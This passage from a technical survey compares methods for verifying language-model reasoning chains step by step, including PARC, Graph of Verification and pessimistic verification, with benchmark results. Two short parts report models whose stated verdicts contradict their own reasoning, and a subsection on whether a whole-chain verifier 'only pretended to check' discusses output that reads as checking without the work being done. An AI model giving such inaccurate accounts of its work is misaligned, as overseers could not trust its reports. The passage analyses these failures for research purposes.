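Sometimes the disconnect is visible without an experiment. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) studied models that judge another checker's objection. In one scenario, a patient's dose has risen from 15 mg to 20 mg, and a draft proposes 25 mg. The draft must name the previous dose to return to if there are side effects. This should be 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg. A prewritten objection claims that the draft has chosen the wrong dose.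 The model explains whether the objection is correct, then records a verdict.

In one trial, GPT-5-mini rightly concluded that the objection was mistaken but recorded it as correct. In another, it argued against a correct objection but recorded it as correct, so the trial counted as a success. Ekekezie did not measure how often this happened, and both examples come from a small model at low reasoning settings. More often, models stated the right interpretation and then set it aside. In all 178 trials where they wrongly rejected a clearly explained objection, they mentioned the right interpretation, but it determined the verdict in only two.

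### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier is usually another language model, so it seems to need its own checker, which would need another, and so on. This regress is a serious problem only if each check is as hard as the one before. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing reported issues is easier than finding them. For example, a meta-verifier can confirm an objection that 12 × 8 is not 98 with one multiplication, whereas the original verifier had to look for errors in every step.

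Meta-verification is easiest when the meta-verifier has an answer key. gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* as a verifier, but it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time as a meta-verifier with the experts' notes. Wang and colleagues also got almost the same results from a weaker and a stronger model when the models had to match a judge's reasons to a human-written list. In both cases, the regress of verifiers checking verifiers ends with the people who wrote the key, but this only works for chains that people have already assessed.

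Without a key, whether models accept an objection depends heavily on how the verifier writes it. Ekekezie paired the same flawed drafts with two versions of a correct objection. Models wrongly rejected the objection in 4.2% of trials when it spelled out the reasoning and in 21.3% when it did not. Part of this gap may exist because the version without the reasoning partly contradicted itself in nine of the ten scenarios. Models accepted mistaken objections in 31.2% of trials. Results also varied greatly between models, and GPT-5.2's average accuracy across correct and mistaken objections rose from 15.6% with reasoning off to 94.2% at its highest reasoning setting.

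Some systems therefore require objections that are easy to check. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires the verifier to quote the faulty text, explain why it fails and show which conclusion the error undermines. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a checker with limited resources can evaluate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead narrows the meta-verifier's task, allowing it to dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies what the verifier reported as missing or misstated.

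These checks make it practical to collect many critiques. If each critique has an independent 10% chance of finding a real error, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. However, 64 critiques of a sound proof are just as likely to include an invented error if each has the same independent chance of inventing one, so the meta-verifier has to remove invented errors without removing real ones. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same model learns both verification and meta-verification, so it may approve its own misconceptions, and more critiques would not help with an error it never detects.

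Meta-verification is no easier than verification when the verifier reports no errors, because confirming that a proof has none requires checking all of it. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids this by accepting critiques that report no errors, whereas the prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) requires finding missed errors as well as false alarms, which amounts to verifying the solution again. Meta-verification is also only slightly easier when the dispute is about whether an omitted argument is routine or a serious gap, because settling it may require proving the missing part.

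## Does checking each step against only its premises work better?

A judge that reads a whole chain has to identify which earlier results each step uses, and unrelated text can distract it. One remedy is to show the judge only a single step and its premises. The judge then cannot rely on the final answer when it checks an intermediate step.

### Chains that cite their own premises

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried checking each step against only its premises with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They had the model reason in a format called Natural Program, in which it numbers the facts of the question, then numbers each step and cites the statements that step uses. The facts of the school question would be #1 to #5, and step 4 of the chain would begin "#9 (by #7 #8)", where #7 is the 30 pencils and #8 is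 the 81 remaining pens. To check the step, the model reads #7, #8 and #9 and ends with "yes" or "no". A step may also use common knowledge that isn't listed, such as November having 30 days.

The table gives averages over six datasets, each with 50 sound and 50 flawed examples that people had labelled.

| What the verifier reads | Sound reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
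| The whole chain | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without a worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Whole-chain verification was close to useless because GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything. Checking step by step made it much more critical, but it also rejected 34% of the sound reasoning. Removing irrelevant statements mainly reduced these false rejections, which fell to 15%, while the share of flawed reasoning that the model caught rose only from 48% to 54%. The worked example in the prompt made a larger difference than the choice of premises.

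Results also varied by task, averaging 84% on GSM8K but 51% on joining the last letters of several words, where almost every step depends on all the steps before it.

Better checking did not improve the accuracy of final answers. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling and colleagues sampled ten chains per problem, checked each step three times and took the majority verdict. They dropped every chain with a failed step and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. On GSM8K, accuracy was 87.62% for a vote among ordinary chains, 87.05% for Natural Program chains without the check, and 86.01% with it. The check also slightly lowered accuracy on the other five datasets.

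On most GSM8K problems, the vote was too lopsided for the check to change the result. On the 8.4% of problems with the closest votes, the check removed 46.2% of the chains with right answers but only 40.6% of those with wrong answers. Of the right-answer chains it removed, 76.3% contained faulty reasoning. Based on these and related figures, the verifier caught an estimated 75% of the flawed chains with right answers and wrongly removed an estimated 21% of the sound ones.

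Oddly, the verifier caught flawed chains more often when their answers were right. This may be because Ling and colleagues count a wrong citation as faulty reasoning. In one of their examples, March had 0.81 inches of rain and April had 0.35 inches less. The model correctly subtracts to get 0.46 but cites only the second fact. A verifier given only the cited premises has no source for the 0.81, so it should reject the step even though the arithmetic is right. Misreadings of the question are harder to catch. Asked how many pennies a girl had, GPT-3.5 converted her quarters into pennies too, and the verifier missed the mistake.

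### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program requires the model to write its chain in a special format. Mukherjee and colleagues instead start from an ordinary chain and have a language model add the premises. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. Their procedure has four parts:

1. For each step, a model reads the question and all earlier steps and lists the premises.
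2. A model checks the calculation in the step, without seeing anything else.
3. A model reads the step with the question and its premises, and decides whether it follows. The prompt tells the model to assume that the premises are correct.
4. A program traces the dependency graph and relabels any step that passed both checks but has a wrong premise.

On the faulty school chain, the model rejects 12 × 8 = 98 in part 2 and passes the other four calculations. In part 3, it reads step 3 with the question and step 1, accepts 98, as instructed, and agrees that giving away 15 pens leaves 83. Steps 2, 4 and 5 also pass. Only step 1 has failed at this point, and the trace then marks steps 3, 4 and 5 as accumulation errors.

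The two checks catch different mistakes. If step 1 were 12 × 9 = 108, it would pass the calculation check, and only comparing it with the question would show that each box holds 8 pens, not 9.

Mistakes in finding the premises can change the labels in several ways, even if the checks themselves work well.

| Mistake in the premises | Effect on the faulty school chain |
|---|---|
| Step 3 lacks step 1, and the check objects to the unexplained 98 | step 3 becomes a native error |
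| Step 3 lacks step 1, but the check passes it anyway | steps 3, 4 and 5 all count as correct |
| Step 2 gains step 1 | step 2 becomes an accumulation error |
| Step 4 gains step 1 | no change |

A missing premise can also make a sound chain fail. If step 3 of the sound chain lacks its link to step 1, a verifier may judge 96 unsupported, even though it could recover the number from the question. An extra premise does little harm in part 3, but it can do harm in the trace if it links a step to an unrelated error, as in the third row. Indirect premises, as in the fourth row, do no such harm because the error would reach the step anyway.

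### How reliably do models find premises?

The larger models found most of the premises. Recall across four mathematics datasets was 96% to 98% for Llama 3.1 70B, 90% to 94% for GPT-4o and 89% to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 60% to 73% for the 7B Qwen model. The three larger models had lower precision than recall, at 69% to 86%.

A model with 90% recall can still miss at least one premise link in most chains. The average chain in the dataset has about 11 links. If the model misses each link independently with a probability of 10%, it will find all 11 in only 31% of chains of that length. With 97% recall, it will find them all in 72%.

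Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each earlier step separately. This takes ten calls for the five-step school chain, and the number grows with the square of the chain's length. On GSM8K chains with right answers, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. On chains with inserted errors, both fell. The models often listed indirect premises, such as step 1 for step 4. The pairwise question is also awkward because neither 81 nor 30 alone is enough to verify step 4.

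Later work has refined the task. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tells the model to list only direct dependencies, give its confidence in each link, and leave out links with confidence below 0.3. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a similar definition of premises but draws one arrow from the whole set to the step, to show that the premises jointly support it. If a step has several minimal sets of premises, the graph uses one of them.

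### Where the improvement comes from

To test the full procedure, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 chains that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. The final answer is right in 203 chains and wrong in 214. GPT-4o made the other 190 by inserting an error into a chain that had reached the right answer and adjusting the later steps to match.

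The PARC experiment compared PARC with a judge that also labels one step per call but reads all the earlier steps. It therefore tests how much context a decomposed verifier should have, not whether decomposed verification is better than whole-chain verification. When GPT-4o identified the premises itself, its average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH.

The next table shows accuracy by type of step in the GSM8K chains with wrong answers.

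| Judge and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, own premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, own premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from classifying accumulation errors more accurately. The averages fit a mix of about one third correct steps, slightly more native errors and slightly fewer accumulation errors. With that mix, accumulation errors account for about 9.4 points of GPT-4o's 11.4-point gain and 13.5 points of Llama's 16.2-point gain. The net effect of catching more native errors but rejecting more correct steps is only 2 to 3 points.

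But in PARC, the program uses the graph to label accumulation errors once the language model has found a native error, so the model never has to judge them. The other judge had to recognise accumulation errors itself, with a prompt that made this difficult. The prompt included the instruction "Focus ONLY on whether the current step is valid", and a step with an accumulation error is valid. It also listed using a wrong value as a logical inconsistency and using a wrong intermediate result as an accumulation error, so 98 − 15 = 83 could be either. A judge that called this step a logical inconsistency would have noticed the problem but still been marked wrong.

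A fairer comparison would apply the same trace to the verdicts of the judge that reads everything. It would also give both methods the same number of checks per step. PARC checks each step twice and rejects it if either check fails, which by itself would tend to catch more errors and reject more correct steps.

The trace is still useful because it makes the verdict on a later step depend on that step's premises by design, as a faithful judgement requires. However, the experiment is only weak evidence that a model judges an individual step better when it sees less of the chain.

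The labels in PERL came from OpenAI's o1-preview, which judged the steps with the correct final answer available for comparison. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premises in 4 and the error labels in 5. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement about errors could be from about 2% to 16%. Mislabelled steps don't necessarily favour either method, but they make a difference of 2 or 3 points hard to trust.

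### Weaker models and harder problems

Narrowing the context made some models reject many more sound steps. In MATH chains with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 96.2% to 77.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 90.6% to 51.0%. PARC made the 8B model a worse verifier overall, lowering its average over all MATH chains from 60.2% to 54.9%.

The models' low accuracy on the right-answer chains is more likely due to judging harder steps poorly in isolation than to missing premises. The 8B model's premise recall on MATH was only 82%, but giving both models o1-preview's premises instead hardly helped. Mukherjee and colleagues found that accuracy on these chains was still only 51.7% for the 8B model and 78.1% for the 70B model. The reference premises may have gaps too, though.

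Reference premises made little difference elsewhere either. When the three strongest models in this comparison used their own premises, their average accuracy was usually within 1 point of their accuracy with the reference premises, and at most 3.5 points lower. So finding premises is probably not the main obstacle for larger models, at least on problems of this kind.

All the models did better on inserted errors than on natural ones. Using its own premises, GPT-4o correctly labelled 86.7% of the steps in GSM8K chains with inserted errors, but 65.2% in chains where Llama had made its own mistakes. The inserted errors were easier even though GPT-4o had carried them through the later steps. *C2-Faith* left the later steps unchanged when it inserted errors.

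### An independent test

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested PARC on the 400 GSM8K chains in ProcessBench, which have human labels.

| Model | Sound chains passed, whole chain | Sound chains passed, PARC | First errors located, whole chain | First errors located, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.5% | 83.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.3% | 75.1% | 65.7% | 68.6% |
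| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 89.1% | 68.6% | 63.8% |

PARC's ProcessBench score was 6 points higher than that of whole-chain verification with the smaller Qwen model, about 5 points lower with the larger one and with Llama, and almost the same with DeepSeek. The whole-chain figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, so differences in prompts or settings may explain part of these gaps. ProcessBench also counts only the first error, so tracing accumulation errors doesn't raise PARC's score. The mixed result fits the small gain on native errors in PERL. Graph of Verification, a related method that can check steps in blocks, did better than PARC on both measures with all four models.

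On 450 medical chains, some with planted errors, PARC located a larger share of the errors than whole-chain verification did for three models (by 6 to 8 percentage points), but passed a smaller share of the sound chains (by 6 to 11 points). With DeepSeek, PARC located fewer errors and passed more sound chains. PARC never located more than 36% of the errors, so narrowing the context did not make up for the difficulty of the subject.

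Wang and colleagues argue that checking a step only against what comes before it can flag the wrong step, because an early mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next, and then has a model compare possible sources of the error. It located more first errors than PARC in every comparison on these two datasets.

The argument is persuasive for imperfect verifiers, which may miss a misreading of the question until it leads to an absurd result. A perfect verifier would reject the misreading immediately. Testing whether each step supports the next also works poorly for chains with independent steps. In the school chain, the number of pens doesn't support the calculation of the number of pencils, although both are correct. The method therefore needs its later stages to distinguish such cases from real errors.

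### Dropping bad premises instead of tracing them

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that removes unsound steps before judging the next one. ARES starts with the facts in the question. A model estimates the probability that the first step follows from them, and the program keeps the step as a premise with that probability. It repeats this for each later step, using only the claims it has kept, and averages the results over many runs.

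In the faulty school chain, ARES would almost always drop 12 × 8 = 98. Step 3 would then get a low score because nothing supports the 98. ARES thus catches accumulation errors without a dependency graph, but it does not distinguish them from native errors, which makes the chain harder to repair.

You and colleagues prove that the average is close to its true value if the number of runs *N* is large enough:

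*N* ≥ log(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²),

where *m* is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it for any step. For five steps, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this means 265 runs, or up to 1,325 checks. The guarantee covers only the randomness of the sampling. If the model wrongly believes that a step follows, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

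ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3% on very long synthetic chains, 27.6 points above the other methods, but it had no advantage on PRMBench. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% there and a judge that read the whole chain scored 64.3%. With the small model Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 63.6% and the judge scored 67.5%. Removing bad premises seems to help most when an error affects many later steps.

### Premise extraction with a stronger model

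In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used PARC's method of finding all of a step's premises at once in ReasonDiag, a tool that shows readers a chain's premises and errors. They ran it with GPT-5 on 13 long chains with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 made checkable claims. The system looks up factual claims on the web and translates logical steps into formulas for a solver.

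ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the erroneous sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were errors. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8%, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were errors, so it had the higher F1 score (0.470 against 0.386). Chen and colleagues deliberately favoured recall, for instance by flagging factual claims with conflicting or missing sources. They did not measure how well GPT-5 found the premises, so the results don't show which mistakes came from the premises and which came from the translation or the searches.

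They did find that 44.48% of the false alarms came from error propagation, where the system misjudged a few early steps and then flagged many later ones. The same could happen in the sound school chain. If a verifier wrongly rejected step 1, the trace would also mark steps 3, 4 and 5 as accumulation errors, for a total of four false rejections.

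## How much of the chain should be checked at once, and with what context?

In PARC, the verifier judges one step at a time and sees only the question and that step's premises. A system could instead judge several steps in one call, or judge one step while showing the verifier everything before it. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats how much is judged at once and how much context is shown as separate settings.

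### Units, context and order

Graph of Verification starts from a dependency graph whose nodes include the facts given in the question as well as the reasoning steps. It sorts the steps so that every premise comes before the step that uses it. The school chain has three such orders. Step 1 must come before step 3, and steps 4 and 5 come last, but step 2 can come first, second or third.

The program then checks the steps in that order. A step *c* passes if

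*T*(*c*) = (every direct premise of *c* has passed) and Verify(*c* | *P*),

where Verify is a language model's judgement of the inference and *P* is the set of statements the model sees. *P* must include all the direct premises of *c*, and it may include any other earlier statements that have passed.

By this rule, the slip 12 × 8 = 98 makes steps 3, 4 and 5 fail along with step 1, as in PARC's trace. In practice the program stops at the first failure and reports only step 1. This saves calls and is all ProcessBench requires, but someone repairing the chain doesn't learn whether step 2 is sound. If steps 1 and 2 were both wrong, the program would report whichever it checked first.

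Stopping early also means that every earlier statement in the verifier's context has already passed. The ProcessBench prompt labels these statements "Correct Preceding Steps". A verifier that misses the slip in step 1 will then be given 98 as a verified number, which is a good reason to pass everything that follows.

Neighbouring steps in the order can be grouped into a block, which the model judges in one call. To judge a block, the model needs only the premises that come from outside it. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, steps 1 and 3 could form a block about pens that relies only on the question, and steps 2, 4 and 5 could form a block that also relies on the 81 from step 3. Fang and colleagues want each block to be a complete unit, such as a lemma or a paragraph. Putting every step in a single block is the same as whole-chain verification.

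### Number triangles

To test the smallest units, Fang and colleagues wrote a program that starts with five random four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to form the next row, and repeats this until one number remains, for a total of ten sums. The program made 500 of these triangles, changed one digit of one result in 254 of them, and carried the wrong number through the later sums. The verifier had to find the first wrong sum or report that there was none.

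| Model | Sound passed, whole chain | Sound passed, sum by sum | Errors located, whole chain | Errors located, sum by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 83.3% | 23.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 95.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 99.1% | 11.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 97.9% | 23.2% | 97.6% |

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also varied the size of the triangle in the version published at AAAI in March 2026. With eight starting numbers, which give 28 sums, the 72B model's ProcessBench-style score was 49.5 when it checked the whole chain and 98.1 when it checked sum by sum. With two starting numbers, there is only one sum and so nothing to split. The 72B model gained nothing in that case, but the 7B model's score still rose from 82.3 to 97.1, a gain that must come from the change of prompt.

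The gains are large, but the experiment doesn't test whether a verifier can follow links between steps. Each sum contains the two numbers it adds, so the prompt shows the model only that sum. Suppose the school chain correctly found 96 pens in step 1 but continued with 98 − 15 = 83 in step 3. A verifier that saw only step 3 would pass it.

### Did the whole-chain verifier only pretend to check?

The whole-chain prompt instructed the model to check each sum, and the output read as if the model had done so. Fang and colleagues nevertheless write that the verification "remains unfaithful". The scores alone can't establish this, because a verifier that did check every sum but made mistakes would also score badly.

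The three larger models accepted every sound triangle, but a verifier that added the numbers and sometimes made mistakes should reject some. This suggests that their verdicts on whole triangles rarely depended on whether the sums were right, even though the models caught most of the wrong sums when given each sum alone.

When the 32B model checked a whole chain at once, its reported output averaged 153 tokens per triangle (a token is a word, part of a word or a piece of a number), or about 15 per sum. That is roughly enough to copy out a sum, with no room for working. The model may well have copied each sum and marked it correct without adding it up, which would justify the word "unfaithful". The sum-by-sum checks used 18 times as much output, so the improvement could come from the extra working rather than from splitting the chain. A fairer test would make the whole-chain verifier write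 out its working for each sum too.

### Paragraph by paragraph

For ProcessBench, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph of a solution as a block instead of extracting a graph. They kept the original order and showed the verifier the question and all earlier paragraphs. The experiment therefore tests the effect of checking smaller units, but not of narrowing the premises. The next table gives the results for the OlympiadBench problems.

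| Model | Sound passed, whole chain | Sound passed, by paragraph | Errors located, whole chain | Errors located, by paragraph | Score, whole chain | Score, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 74.9% | 25.4% | 30.1% | 32.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 83.4% | 30.9% | 42.3% | 44.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% | 79.9% | 22.4% | 55.0% | 35.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% | 84.0% | 33.7% | 49.4% | 48.9 | 62.2 |
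| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% | 57.0% | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1% | 67.2% | 47.3% | 57.6% | 56.8 | 62.0 |

All six models located more errors, but four of them also rejected more sound chains. Llama's false rejections rose from 10.0% to 35.4%. On the easier GSM8K problems, its score stayed at 78.6 because it found more errors but accepted fewer sound chains. Fang and colleagues argue that the method helps most on complex problems. This holds for Llama and the two largest Qwen models, but GPT-4.1 nano gained 14.6 points on GSM8K and only 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On GSM8K, checking by paragraph took the 32B model 3.6 times as much compute as checking the whole chain in one pass.

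The conference version also compares Graph of Verification with PARC, but it takes PARC's scores from a public reply to reviewers, so prompts and settings may differ. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang and colleagues ran both methods on the same models. On GSM8K, Graph of Verification accepted 4 to 22 percentage points more of the sound chains than PARC and located 2 to 10 points more of the errors. Seeing all the earlier text seems to have helped these models avoid many false rejections, although some of PARC's false rejections come from checking each step twice.

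The advantage didn't carry over to medical chains. Graph of Verification had the higher combined score with Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and PARC did with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama.

Most of these models date from 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, benefited differently. On GSM8K, it located about 80% of the errors with either whole-chain verification or Graph of Verification, but checking by paragraph cut its false rejections from 20.7% to 4.7%.

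### What many checks cost

When a chain must pass every check, small rates of false rejection compound. If each check wrongly rejects a sound unit with probability *r*, and the mistakes are independent, a sound chain passes all *m* checks with probability (1 − *r*)^*m*.

| False rejections per check | 4 checks | 13 checks | 28 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| 5% | 81% | 51% | 24% |
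| 10% | 66% | 25% | 5% |

If a verifier has a 10% chance of raising a false objection at each check, a sound chain of 13 steps passes about a quarter of the time when each step is checked separately, and about two thirds of the time when the steps are checked in four blocks. This assumes that a block is no more likely to draw a false objection than a single step. If each step inside a block carried the same 10% risk, grouping the steps would make no difference. False objections also tend to cluster, for instance when unusual notation draws several in one solution, so more sound chains may pass than calculated here.

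False rejections also make it harder to locate real errors. If the first error is in step 7 and each of the six steps before it has a 10% chance of a false rejection, the verifier reaches step 7 only 53% of the time.

This may explain why Graph of Verification's score fell as number triangles grew when Wang and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 99.4 with two starting numbers, 90.6 with four, 72.3 with six and 46.6 with eight. A verifier that caught every wrong sum but rejected 3.5% of the correct ones would score about 98, 86, 67 and 47. Accumulated false rejections are a simpler explanation than the one Wang and colleagues suggest. They connect their results to the growing distance between an error and its visible effects, but a wrong sum in a triangle is visible immediately.

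By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B's score of 98.1 on 28 sums means it wrongly rejected at most about one correct sum in 700. Checking small units works well when each check is this reliable, though a calculator would be better still. *Grading the Graders* also points out that the size of the unit is independent of whether the judgement is based on a language model's opinion or on objective ground truth.

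### Very short checks

Checking every step takes less compute if the verifier doesn't explain its judgements. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Node-wise Consistency Verification, which splits a chain into small assertions. For each assertion, the verifier is given the problem and the earlier assertions that passed, and it outputs only whether the new one is correct. It does this three times, and the majority answer is used.

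The table shows the average ProcessBench score for Qwen2.5-32B and, where the paper gives it, the number of tokens per chain.

| Method | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, one written judgement | 45.2 | 177.4 |
| Whole chain, vote of eight | 49.3 | 1,619.2 |
| One short answer per assertion | 54.9 | not reported |
| Three short answers per assertion | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Three written judgements per assertion | 69.0 | not reported |

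In the paper's main comparison, 69.0 is listed as the score for short answers, but in its breakdown of the method, 69.0 is the score for written judgements. The token count of 28.1 therefore belongs with the score of 61.4.

The 28-token figure must also exclude the text the verifier reads, since the problem alone is often longer than that. The verifier rereads the problem and the earlier assertions for each check, so total input grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. The claimed saving of up to 58 times holds for output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens, but it overstates the saving in total computation.

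With the triangles, the smaller units came with far more written working, which left open whether splitting the chain helps by itself. Here, the short answers involved much less output than a judgement of the whole chain and still scored higher. Splitting the chain can therefore help without extra working, although working adds a further 7.6 points.

Voting should reduce false rejections. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound assertion, a majority of three does so 2.8% of the time, and a sound chain passes 13 such votes 69% of the time instead of 25%. The paper also describes a stricter rule in which any one of the three answers can reject the assertion. Under that rule, the same chain would pass less than 2% of the time. But three answers from one model often share a mistake, so the real benefit is smaller. Even with voting, Llama 3.3 70B passed 54.3%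 of the sound OlympiadBench chains, compared with 90.0% when it judged whole chains, and its score on GSM8K fell from 78.6 to 70.5.

### Rejecting on any flaw, with the whole proof in view

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, deliberately use the strict rule. They argue that verifiers of hard proofs fail mainly by missing errors, so one well-founded objection should be enough to reject a proof.

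The simplest version of the method checks the whole proof several times. The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a serious error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. In each call, the verifier is told to judge only one part, but it also sees the problem and the complete proof, including what comes after that part.

Huang and colleagues measured balanced F1 for accepting or rejecting whole proofs, so the verifier didn't have to locate the error. They measured token use in output tokens, counting each input token as an eighth of an output token.

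| Verifier | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 checks of the whole proof | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 11,680 |

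The progressive method came close to or exceeded the result of 12 full checks at a fifth to under a third of the cost. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini passed 92.3% of the sound proofs after the first check and 85.7% after all seven. The six later checks therefore rejected only about 7% of the sound proofs that remained. This loss is much smaller than the table of independent mistakes would suggest, since seven independent checks that each wrongly rejected 10% of sound proofs would pass only 48% of them.

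Some of those rejections were probably right. Huang and colleagues sorted the verifier's objections in samples of supposedly false rejections. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 objections pointed to critical errors that the human graders had missed, 9 concerned minor flaws, and 2 were nonsense. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 pointed to critical errors. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The true rates are uncertain because the samples are small, the method's designers did the sorting, and they reviewed only one kind of disagreement. Still, strict checking seems to suit strong models better, because more of their objections are real.

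Majority voting helped with the small assertions above but brought almost no gain on whole proofs, as with gpt-oss-20B on Hard2Verify. This is possibly because a verifier's mistakes on small assertions are partly random, so voting cancels them, while most of its readings of a long proof miss the same subtle error.

Better verification also improved solutions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 full checks per round, and 22 with the progressive method, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the full checks. Huang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 models on MathArena Apex 2025, which has 12 contest problems that are harder on average, and ran each setting three times. Accuracy rose clearly over the rounds of revision with either kind of check, and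 the progressive method was again more efficient.

### Checking only where chains disagree

Another way to reduce checking is to sample several chains and check only the points where they differ. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write three chains and turn each one into a graph of quoted claims. The model matches claims about the same fact and picks out the conflicts. A larger verifier then works out the disputed fact from the question, without being told the chains' final answers. If it refutes a claim that supports the majority answer, the first model may answer once more. Otherwise, the majority answer is kept.

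If two of three school chains said 98 pens and the third said 96, the verifier would have to work out how many pens 12 boxes of 8 contain. If all three said 98, it would have nothing to check. The method can therefore save effort, but it can't find an error that the chains share.

Compared with a plain vote, the method raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 72.09% to 72.74% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.17% to 66.58% with Llama 3.1 8B. Over 4,868 questions with Qwen, it corrected 63 answers and made 29 correct answers wrong. These results measure the accuracy of answers, so they don't show how well the verifier judges chains.

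The graphs may contribute little. On 160 questions, the full method got 118 right, a version without graph links got 117, and a plain vote got 116. A version that kept the graphs but didn't require the refuted claim to support the majority answer got 119. Liu and colleagues don't report token usage or claim that the method is efficient. Their Qwen run took about 67 GPU-hours for 5,868 questions, or 41 GPU-seconds each.

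Graph of Verification also adapts its method to answering questions. The model writes a chain, checks it paragraph by paragraph, and rewrites its answer if a paragraph fails. Average accuracy was 69.20% with Qwen and 57.99% with Llama, compared with 71.56% and 64.40% for an ordinary chain with no checks. Small models may reject so many sound paragraphs when checking their own work that accuracy falls, but the adapted method also had a shorter limit on its first answer, which could have contributed to the drop.

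### When less context helps and when it harms

The methods combine the two settings in different ways.

| Method | What the verifier judges in one call | What else it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain verification | the entire chain | the question |
| PARC | one step | the question and the step's premises |
| Graph of Verification, triangles | one sum | nothing |
| Graph of Verification, ProcessBench | one paragraph | the question and all earlier paragraphs |
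| Node-wise Consistency Verification | one assertion | the question and all earlier assertions |
| Progressive pessimistic verification | the whole proof, then smaller parts | the question and the whole proof |

There is stronger evidence for checking smaller units than for giving the verifier less context. Graph of Verification on ProcessBench, Node-wise Consistency Verification and the progressive method all did better than a single check of the whole chain in most comparisons, while still showing the verifier at least everything that came before the unit being checked.

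Less context is useful when a unit contains everything needed to check it, as each sum in a triangle does, or when its premises are known exactly. It also helps verifiers that are easily distracted by irrelevant text. In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected far fewer sound steps when it saw only the cited premises. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested on GSM8K did better with all the earlier text, perhaps because they are less easily distracted.

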